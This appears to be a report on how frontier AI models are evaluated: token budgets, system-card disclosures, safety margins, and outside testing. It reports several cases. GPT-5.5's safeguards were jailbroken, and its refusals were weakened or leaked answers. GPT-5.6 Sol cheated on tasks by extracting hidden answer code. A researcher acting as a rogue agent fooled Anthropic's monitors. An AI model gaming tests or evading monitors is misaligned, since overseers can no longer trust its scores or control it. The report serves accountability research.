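*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores change when a model is allowed to work for longer. The main experiment covered six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The paper added earlier AISI data on two cyber tests, including results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026.

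In the main experiment, each model got 5 to 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance, and could submit up to 999 answers. When its working record grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary so the model could continue. The researchers ran everything twice, once telling the model whether each answer was right and once confirming only that they had saved it.

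AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25 percent on software engineering tests and about 22 percent on mathematics and academic questions, although the academic test stopped at 5 million. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's short cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

AISI estimated the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A developer that stopped at the smaller budget could truthfully have reported that its model handles two-hour tasks. A capability threshold set at an eight-hour task, like the one in METR's sample framework, would fall between the two results, though METR's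 clause requires only 50 percent reliability.

A tight token budget limits models most on long tasks. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. The pattern varies a lot between tasks, and AISI has tested it only in cyber and software engineering. Developers usually worry more about long attacks than short ones, and a test limited to a million tokens may end before the model has had a fair chance to complete a long one. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

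More computing does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. More thinking can even hurt performance. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tests in Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode, than without it. A developer therefore needs to try several settings, not just the one that uses the most computing.

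How the token budget is divided among attempts also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among several shorter attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model must keep working in the same computer environment. For a long break-in, for example, twelve attempts with a million tokens each are a poor substitute for one attempt with twelve million.

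These results probably understate the effect for the newest models. The researchers deliberately used simple techniques, with no test-specific scaffolding, and found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones. The models in the study are also at least eight months old.

Testing with a large budget is expensive, and an attacker may not be able to afford that much either. A low-budget score still indicates what someone with little money could do today. METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a raw score is enough if spending more barely changes it, but that the measure has to take the budget into account if the score keeps rising with spending. A developer could follow this rule by publishing scores at two or three budgets, or by stating whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

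### What five developers disclosed

The table shows what the institute's July 2026 index recorded for five models. The Google DeepMind column includes its earlier framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, to which the company referred readers for details. An "agent" here is a model running in scaffolding.

| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta: Muse Spark | xAI: Grok 4.1 |
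|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Several snapshots; released version in the final round | Several checkpoints; released version in the final round | Deep Think mode; cyber tests also without it. Later changes described | Released version; some tests on Meta's assistant | None listed |
| Refusals removed | Yes, for CBRN, AI research and influence campaigns | Reduced, for cyber tests and outside biology testers | None listed for internal tests | Yes, for CBRN and social engineering | Yes, for tests of dangerous abilities |
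| Prompts | None listed | A "zero-day" prompt on CVE-Bench | Multi-turn questions for different threats | None listed | None listed |
| Tools and scaffolding | Biology and search tools; imitation Firefox process | Linux machine with hacking tools; browser for protein tasks | Software that enforces planning in stages; METR's "Modular" scaffold | Simple agent with command line and Python; biology tools | None listed |
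| Attempts | Pass@1 on Cybench, 10 trials; 5 trials per Firefox crash type | Pass@12 from 16 runs; pass@1 from 3 runs on CVE-Bench | None listed | Pass@1 to pass@30 on Cybench; up to 10 answers per task on one CBRN test | None listed |
| Token or time budget | Extended thinking in most CBRN tests; none in cyber tests | "High" computing time on one cyber test | Deep Think, no amount | Summaries to allow long runs, no amount | None listed |

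The index lists no fine-tuning for any of the five, apart from the versions with fewer refusals, and gives no figure for staff time. A blank is only weak evidence that a developer left something out. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "Not Mentioned" for Grok 4, although xAI's card had described tests without safeguards.

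The budget row is the least informative. "Extended thinking" and "high" computing time are settings with no amounts given, and an "agentic harness" could stop a model after 500,000 tokens or 50 million. AISI's results suggest that the token limit could matter more than most of the details the developers gave. The limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens that the index lists for GPT-5.5 come from AISI's own tests of the model.

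Anthropic's entries also show that one card can describe very different levels of effort. Anthropic used extended thinking in most of its CBRN tests, but ran cyber tests on Opus 4.7 without it and with default settings. The model did have a "think" tool for reasoning between steps, which may have partly compensated. A reader who judged the whole card by its biology chapter would overestimate the effort behind the cyber scores.

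Some companies disclosed more in 2026 than in 2025. The institute had found nothing on elicitation for Meta's Llama 4, whereas its entry on Muse Spark is among the most detailed. For GPT-5, OpenAI had named custom training, scaffolding and prompting without saying which tests used them, but the entry for GPT-5.5 links most techniques to particular tests. Google DeepMind's entry became less specific. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the institute recorded 10 to 50 attempts on cyber tests and a choice between 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours on machine learning tasks. The 2026 entry has no comparable numbers.

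None of the three spring 2025 cards that Reed and colleagues examined gave full details of elicitation for any chemical or biological benchmark, so developers' reporting on elicitation was weak at the start of the period.

Later cards sometimes give more numbers on test effort. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Claude Opus 5 was close to Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5 with a two-hour budget but fell behind at six hours. The two-hour results alone would have made the models look about equally capable. OpenAI's September card for Astra gives the number of attempts for ExploitBench and SRE-Bench, and the hours Astra needed to break into a real browser. Hours are a rough measure of effort because they don't show how many tokens a model used.

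Even a stated budget can be wrong. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and six days later corrected "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". Until then, a reader could reasonably have assumed that the model would do better with more tokens, when its tokens had not been limited at all.

### Keeping the method secret

Developers have good reason to withhold the exact prompts and scaffolding, to protect public safety and trade secrets, but neither concern applies to most of the list. An attacker probably wouldn't benefit from learning that the developer allowed ten attempts, or that six people spent four weeks on the tests.

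The developer of the imaginary Orchard 3 could therefore publish something like this:

> We tested the release version with its refusals removed. It had a command line, a search tool and ten fresh attempts at each break-in, with up to 20 million tokens per attempt. Scores had levelled off by 12 million tokens. Four engineers spent five weeks on prompts and scaffolding. We did no other fine-tuning. We are withholding the prompts.

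This would take a few lines in a system card, and it covers every item on the list except the prompts. The sentence about scores levelling off is probably the most useful, because readers can use it to judge how much a larger budget might have changed the result. The sentence about fine-tuning is also useful, because it names a technique the developer didn't try that a well-funded attacker might.

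*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), recommends that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and print its statement in the card. The third party might confirm that it read the prompts and transcripts and that the description of the elicitation is accurate.

The statement's wording would matter, because "We reviewed the elicitation" could mean that someone read a two-page summary. Reviewers would do better to list what they saw and report whether they tried to improve on the developer's score and, if so, what score they reached. Confirming that a developer made ten attempts is much easier than judging whether a determined attacker could do better, and a reviewer who has only read the developer's files can't say much about the second question. If an outside team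 raised the score from 52 to 70 in a week, that would show that the original elicitation was weak, and the team could publish the finding without revealing any prompts.

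## Checking the margin between result and threshold

If a model still scores below the threshold after a developer has tried hard to bring out a capability, a reader needs to know how far below. A model that scores 69 on a test with a cut-off of 70 is on the safe side only if the score is exactly right and the model never improves.

A safety margin is the distance a developer leaves between its evidence and the point at which the risk would be unacceptable. It has to cover:

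- **measurement error**, because a different set of questions would have produced a different score
- **under-elicitation**, because someone else may get more out of the model than the testers did
- **improvement after testing**, because the developer may continue training and users will find better prompts and tools
- **the time until the next test**, because the company may build a stronger model before it checks again

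Measurement error can make a score too high or too low. The other three nearly always mean that the danger is greater than the score suggests, so they don't cancel out.

### What the EU code and the American laws require

Companies that sign the EU code of practice must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk and to allow for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. Its examples include capabilities that improve after the assessment, under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and people getting round the safeguards. The Model Report must give details of the margin.

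The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises this as a duty to "quantify the safety margin", but the code requires only an "appropriate" margin. A company could give a number, or it could describe the margin in a paragraph and argue that it had complied.

None of the three American laws mentions a margin. Under SB 53, a developer could treat a model that falls one point short of its threshold the same as one that falls fifty points short. But if the developer promises a margin in its own framework, the law requires it to keep that promise.

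### A score of 60 percent and a threshold of 70

A model answers 30 of 50 questions correctly, and the developer's cut-off is 70 percent. The score is 60 percent, which looks like a comfortable ten points below. But the 50 questions are a sample of all those the developer could have asked. If *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions, the usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

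The square root is about 0.069, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.136. The interval runs from about 46 to 74 percent, so the test does not rule out a true score of 70 percent. If the model had answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, the interval would have run from 50.4 to 69.6 percent and just excluded 70.

The developer's next step depends on how its framework treats uncertain results. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold would add safeguards at 29 or more correct answers. A company that waits for the test to "demonstrate" a crossing, the word in Amazon's framework, could hold off until 41, the lowest score whose whole interval lies above 70 percent. With the same test and cut-off, the two companies would make different decisions about every model that scored between 29 and 40.

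The imaginary model Orchard 3 answered 52 of 100 laboratory questions correctly, nine points below its developer's threshold for concern of 61. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 62 percent, so the gap is within sampling error. The previous model scored 38, and another improvement of the same size would take the next model to 66, above the threshold.

To check the margin, a reader needs the number of questions, the number of correct answers and the cut-off, not just a percentage in a bar chart. The reader also needs to know how the developer handled refusals and repeated runs, since ten runs of a 50-question test give 500 answers to only 50 different questions. Related questions provide less information than independent ones. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has three questions about each protocol, and a model that misunderstands one protocol may get all three wrong, so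 the true interval is probably wider than the formula gives. The cut-off can also be uncertain if it comes from only a dozen experts.

Even a correct interval covers only measurement error. The margin needs to be wider than that to allow for the other three problems.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that if a model has not reached the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. The gap, which the company calls a "safety buffer", therefore has to be larger than the progress it expects between two rounds. The company also tests when it detects a significant jump in capability.

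The cyber threshold is a practical example of this because Google's models passed it in 2025. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the tests behind it. A model is at the critical level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. To make this concrete, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases, and asked one or two experts what each phase had cost the attackers. The tests are meant to indicate how much cheaper a model would make such an attack.

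The older set of tests has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. Each one covers a single difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the hard ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to reach the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November 2025. It found an unintended shortcut on two of them, but Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

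Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for models and had commissioned a harder set of 13. These simulate whole attacks, in which the model might have to explore a network, break in, map what it finds and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Based on that preliminary result, Google concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

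Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Because Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold, Google DeepMind did additional cyber testing on the new model, both with and without the Deep Think mode. The model was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor and again reached the alert threshold. Deep Think did not improve its results, even with a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind concluded that the model still did not provide enough help to reach the critical level.

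The conclusion may well be right, but the card gives no cyber scores to support it. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details, and the scores there belong to the weaker model. Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that readers get only a quick summary of the framework tests. For cyber, this is fair. (The same post has the model reaching several alert thresholds, but the card lists only one.)

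The zero out of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence, partly because Google makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. The test is still small, and a model that could complete one in five attacks of this kind would fail all 13 about 5 percent of the time. Google also does not say how many completed attacks would put a model at the critical level, so a reader can't tell whether the next model would reach it by completing two or ten.

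An alert threshold also stops giving warning once models have passed it. Google DeepMind's assumption about future models applies only while the current model is below the threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all above it. For these models, the margin was the distance between their results on the harder tests and the critical level. Google continued to apply cyber safeguards to them, which gives some protection if it misjudged that distance.

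### When the alert threshold moves

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but later analysis persuaded the company that it had not. Google then revised its framework in September 2025, and a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, came out below the alert threshold even though it was no worse at biology. Its scores on one set of laboratory questions had improved significantly, and its virology score had not changed significantly.

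Google says the revised framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That could be true, since models may have been able to reach the old threshold with textbook knowledge that helps nobody build a weapon. But a company that wanted fewer alerts could give the same explanation. Readers could judge it only if Google published the old and new thresholds and both models' results against each.

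The rules readily allow such changes. In February 2025, Google promised a set of early warning tests with "a specific 'alert threshold'". In the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, alert thresholds "may draw on" test results, expert assessments and other information. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, its response may include updating the threshold. This makes sense if the threshold was too low, but it also means an alert can lead to a new threshold instead of new safeguards.

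Readers sometimes have to infer the margin from a document's wording. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's average on AI research tasks was "substantially below" the alert threshold. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, up from 1.04, where 1 is the score of a human reference solution, and its card says only that it "remains beneath" the threshold. Another gain of that size would reach the threshold if it is 1.5, but would still leave the model far below it if it is 3.

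Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about seven pages on cyber risk, where the Gemini 3.1 Pro card had a paragraph and a table row. It covers threat models, the assessment against the critical level, elicitation and outside testing separately. The biology section covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, which could make a margin look larger than it is. It also assesses the model against a Tracked Capability Level, the point where a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm. This level is different from an alert threshold, and Google applies safeguards in proportion to the risk.

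### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Anthropic and OpenAI have often dealt with uncertainty by applying stronger safeguards before they were sure they needed them. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology that July, and GPT-5 in August, without definitive evidence that either model could help a novice cause severe harm. Under a similar rule, Google labels a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly.

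Applying safeguards before a threshold crossing is confirmed can be a good substitute for a numerical margin. If they are the same safeguards the company would use after a confirmed crossing, a model wrongly classified as over the threshold will unnecessarily refuse some biology students, which is much less harmful than the deaths that could result from the opposite mistake. This precaution also removes some of the pressure to interpret an ambiguous result as a pass.

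The precaution works best when the company keeps measuring. OpenAI was unsure from August to September 2026 whether Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber, then concluded that it had. Google was also unsure whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached a threshold, and concluded that it had not. In both cases the precaution was in place while the company was unsure.

OpenAI's precautionary classification in biology has lasted much longer. It was still provisional in the Astra card, more than a year after ChatGPT agent. Readers know which safeguards apply, but not whether the model is just short of the High threshold or far beyond it. OpenAI also has less reason to pay for a laboratory trial when the result would not make the safeguards any stricter.

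Applying the safeguards for one level also does not establish a margin below the next, so a company that treats a model as High in biology still needs evidence about whether it is Critical. OpenAI's protein test is an attempt to provide that evidence. Readers can see the gap between Astra's score and the provisional indicator, although OpenAI does not explain how large a gap it would need.

### Retesting intervals and forecasts

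Some developers limit how far a model can progress between tests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one tested, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute. This measure combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation methods would also trigger an assessment. The policy also called for staff to forecast informally how much test results might improve before the next round.

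These numbers describe the interval, not the margin. To know whether six months is safe, a reader also needs to know how much scores rise in that time and how far the model is from the threshold. Scores can rise sharply from one model to another, as they did on SRE-Bench between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. An alert threshold of 80 percent on that test would have given no warning, because Sol scored well below it and Astra almost reached the maximum.

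Google's April framework lets the company test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if progress suggests that the buffer has become too small. It also gives Google some discretion over retesting, since a later version of a model needs a new assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

Under Measure 1.1 of the EU code, companies must estimate in their frameworks when they expect to have a model beyond the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They can give a time range, but they must state their assumptions. If a company expects to reach the next tier in four months but tests only every six, a regulator can see in advance that a model might reach that tier between tests.

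### The missing number

Google, OpenAI and xAI all write that they use safety margins, but none gives a size. Google comes closest to explaining its margin, which it says accounts for the limits of its threat modelling and its tests. OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks use the phrase "appropriate safety margins", which could describe a margin of any size.

A developer could state one quite briefly. For Orchard 3, it might read:

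> Our threshold for concern is a score of 61. We allow 10 points for sampling error, 5 for elicitation methods we did not try, and 6 for progress before the next test in three months. We will therefore apply biological safeguards to any model that scores 40 or more.

Orchard 3 scored 52, so it would get the safeguards. In effect, 40 is an alert threshold with stated reasoning, so a biologist who thought 5 points was too little to allow for elicitation could dispute that figure directly.

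The obvious objection to subtracting 21 points from the score of 61 is false precision. The score comes from a quiz, and if the quiz is a poor measure of the danger of an attack, the subtraction gives a more elaborate number that is no closer to the truth. Google concedes much of this when it writes that model evaluations are "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", and that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) likewise describes setting and evaluating cyber thresholds as challenging.

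This is a good objection to a margin that covers only sampling error, because doubling the number of questions would shrink that margin without making the quiz any more like a laboratory. But a company that compares a score with a cut-off is already relying on the quiz, and leaving out the margin treats both numbers as exact. It would be better to publish the margin in points and explain what it can't cover, such as whether people who do well on paper with the model's answers can also grow the virus. If the company thinks that gap could outweigh everything else, it can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and it should apply the safeguards whatever the score.

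## Checking who tested the model from outside, and with what access

A developer that writes its own tests and chooses its own margin can make mistakes that nobody inside notices, and it has commercial reasons to want a reassuring result. Most large developers therefore involve outsiders and name some of them in the system card. These outsiders do very different jobs, so a reader can't learn much from the names alone.

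In *outside testing*, an organisation gets access to the model and runs its own tests. In *outside review*, it examines the developer's tests, results and reasoning, possibly without using the model. In a *compliance audit*, like the one Illinois will require from 2028, an organisation checks whether the developer kept the promises in its framework.

For the imaginary Orchard 3, an outside tester might ask the model 200 virology questions that the developer has never seen. A reviewer would read the developer's own 100 questions and judge whether 61 was a sensible cut-off. An auditor would check that the developer added safeguards at the score set in its framework. If the 100 questions had little to do with growing a virus, a good reviewer would object, but the auditor could still report full compliance.

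### Questions to ask about each evaluator

When a developer names an outside tester, a reader can ask:

- Which version of the model did it test, and did the developer change the model afterwards?
- Did it have a version without filters and trained refusals?
- Could it read the model's reasoning, or only the answers?
- How many days did it have?
- What was its budget in tokens and staff time?
- Who paid for the work?
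- Could it publish its findings, and did the developer have to approve the text?
- Who wrote the account in the system card?

The answers about access, time and budget show how likely the evaluator was to find a problem, and those about money, publication and wording show how likely the public was to hear about it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) is a good document to practise on because it has separate sections on five evaluators. They include the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the security company Irregular, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

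| Evaluator | Subject | Version | Time or budget in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release versions, content filters off | 2 to 9 April |
| CAISI | Biology, cyber | A launch version and one with reduced refusals | None |
| UK AISI | Cyber, safeguards | A launch version and one with reduced refusals | 50 million tokens per attempt on short tasks, 100 million on simulated networks |
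| Irregular | Cyber | Not stated | None |
| Apollo Research | Deception, sabotage | A version representative of the final model, and an earlier one | None |

The detail on outside tests is uneven. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, but a reader can't tell whether the model failed the other four or refused them. OpenAI reports that CAISI's biology tests showed no broad increase in capabilities relevant to national security over a helpful-only version of GPT-5, but it gives no scores. The comparison is also not very reassuring, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5 as High in biology.

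AISI also tested the safeguards against cyber misuse. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got the model to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from separate red-teaming campaigns, but the card contains no outside confirmation that they also blocked AISI's jailbreak. A reader who saw only "tested by UK AISI" would probably assume that AISI had approved the final safeguards.

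### What developers told the survey

Details of the terms on which outside testers work often come from another source. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The table combines those replies with what the institute found in the companies' documents.

| Developer and model | Outside organisations named | Most open version given to any of them | Longest access | Publication |
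|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | CAISI, AISI, SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo | Helpful-only | Two to three weeks | Evaluators may publish after OpenAI's review. OpenAI has the final say over the card |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Pre-release versions; no level of access stated | Not stated | AISI may publish after Anthropic's review. Anthropic wrote its own summary |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters off, trained refusals still present | Two to three weeks | Google's own summary, with Google having the final say |
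| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo, Irregular, and four biosecurity advisers | Helpful-only | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The survey asked for the highest level of access and the longest period that any evaluator had, so the answers describe the best case. OpenAI's entry lists a helpful-only model and more than two weeks of access, but SecureBio had eight days over Easter, at most six of them working days, and a model that still had its trained refusals. Even three weeks contains 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that the EU code describes as appropriate for most risks and methods.

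The institute cites pages in Anthropic's system card for its account of AISI's work. It cites no page in Google DeepMind's card for the three testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose names appear in the company's survey reply. Google reported its own summary as the only form of publication for that model, so readers have no evaluator's account to compare it with.

A list of names can also make outside scrutiny look broader than it was. OpenAI's survey reply mentions METR, which had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it because of limited capacity. Meta's list is the longest, but four of the organisations on it (Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design) helped with work such as modelling threats, designing experiments and interpreting results. This help is useful, but an adviser who helped design a test is not an independent check on it. The survey asked for organisations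 with no financial ties to the company, but the first one Meta named was Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49 percent stake in 2025.

xAI did not answer the survey, and the institute found no outside testing specified in its card. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned none. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the institute found no public mention of any.

The survey also asked about timing, which system cards rarely cover. OpenAI replied that outside testers finished their safety tests after it had made the model broadly available inside the company, whereas Meta replied that its outside testers finished before that point. The order matters if the danger comes from the developer's own use, for example when a model with strong hacking skills works on internal systems, because an outside test that ends a week before public release may then be too late.

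Some of these arrangements have changed since the spring. OpenAI gave SecureBio both the ordinary launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol and a helpful-only version, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls "railfree". Anthropic involved more outside testers. The institute had listed only AISI for Opus 4.7, but in September METR completed evaluations of both Claude Opus 5.5 and an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2.

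### SecureBio's report and OpenAI's summary

OpenAI and SecureBio both published accounts of SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, so readers can check what the developer's summary left out.

The two accounts agree on the dates, the filters and the main conclusions. SecureBio wrote much of OpenAI's text. The card's sentence beginning "Overall, we found that the checkpoint models regularly redirected dual-use queries" also appears in SecureBio's report, where "we" means SecureBio, though a reader of the card would assume it meant OpenAI. OpenAI also kept the most uncomfortable conclusion, that the model's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work remained "a critical biosecurity consideration".

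But OpenAI left out several things that would affect a reader's judgment, starting with the scores. OpenAI's summary puts GPT-5.5 at or near the top on tests of knowledge and above every human expert. SecureBio gives the figures behind this, including 52.0 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.7 percent on a test about especially worrying human pathogens. It also notes that the experts often answered only some of the questions, which limits the human comparison.

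OpenAI's account of the refusals is also more reassuring than SecureBio's. Both describe a model that recognised high-risk requests and declined to give detailed practical help. SecureBio adds that "refusals could be weakened by varying prompt construction", and its experts had weakened some by giving harmless-sounding reasons, without making a concerted effort. OpenAI's card leaves this out. It does keep a broader caveat, that SecureBio had not tested systematically for jailbreaks and was unsure whether a determined user could get round the safeguards. Someone who read only the card would therefore think that question was still open.

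The card also omits the finding that some refusals contained much of the answer. SecureBio tested whether GPT-5.5 could use specialised software to design proteins. On the planning task, the model stated a refusal in every run, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request. On a task in another test, it refused fully or partly in 23 percent of attempts and still usually submitted a partially correct answer. OpenAI mentions the high refusal rate only as a limitation of the analysis. A reader could take the rate as a sign of good safeguards, but a refusal gives much less protection when it comes with much of the answer.

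SecureBio reports that three biologists with doctorates spent about 22 hours talking to the two versions. That is enough time to notice patterns, but a state weapons programme or a persistent group could spend far longer.

The omissions may be innocent, since system cards are long and OpenAI shares its summaries with evaluators to check their accuracy. But each omission makes the safeguards look a little better or the result harder to assess. Readers know about the omissions only because SecureBio was able to publish.

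### When the evaluator relies on the developer's evidence

METR (2026) had unusually good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its Codex software for the tests, and answers to a questionnaire.

METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

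| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared.

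METR's conclusion may be right, and METR is open about how it got there. But its assessment relies on some of OpenAI's scores, so a reader who treats the two organizations' assessments as independent evidence would count those scores twice. It is worth checking whether an outside evaluator's own measurements would support its conclusion without the developer's.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026, was not tied to the release of any model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. It did most of this work in February and March.

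METR studied the companies as well as their models. It asked whether AI agents working inside a company could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, and whether the company would catch them. It tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also examined the companies' monitoring systems and incidents they had reported privately. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

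Some of this testing required more than API access. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. In October, people from METR and Redwood Research did a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

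The publication terms also seem to have been better than those for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentary *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* says the companies had no right to approve the final report. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, mentions that METR also prepared private reports for each company, so the public version leaves out some of what METR told the companies.

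METR argues that periodic assessments of a company are much more promising for risks from misalignment than assessments of one model at its release. This makes sense for dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally, but for a biological threshold, a reader still needs tests of the model that the public will get. Periodic assessments can also become outdated. METR's second round ran from August to October 2026, about four months after the first, and companies released several models in between. Participation is also voluntary, and xAI was not among the four companies in the first round.

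### Who reviews the developer's own tests

The Future of Life Institute also looked for accounts of independent experts checking developers' internal tests of dangerous capabilities and the conclusions drawn from them. Its July entry is "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies, although outsiders had run their own tests on several of the spring models.

METR's outside reviews covered separate documents called risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that particular risks from its models are low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out in October, and METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Anthropic shared unredacted text both times. METR published separate reviews of two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

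METR (2026), published on 8 May 2026, was the most critical of the early reviews. It examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.7 had also relied on staff members' experience, so the objection probably matters beyond this report.

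This kind of criticism is hard to get from outside testing. A tester could have given the model a hundred research tasks without learning that the developer's conclusion depended on a weak survey.

METR also stated the limits of its May review. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on internal test suites and monitoring that the public could not see. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

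More reviews have appeared since the institute finished its index. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research, and published the results on 20 October and 5 November. MCNAIR's review of the chemical and biological assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 comes even closer to what the institute was looking for, because it covers tests for a specific capability threshold. But the practice has not spread far. METR lists six reviews of companies' risk reports or test methods since October 2025, and five of them concern Anthropic. The sixth covered the methods OpenAI used to test its open-weight model gpt-oss.

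### Confidentiality, payment and the right to publish

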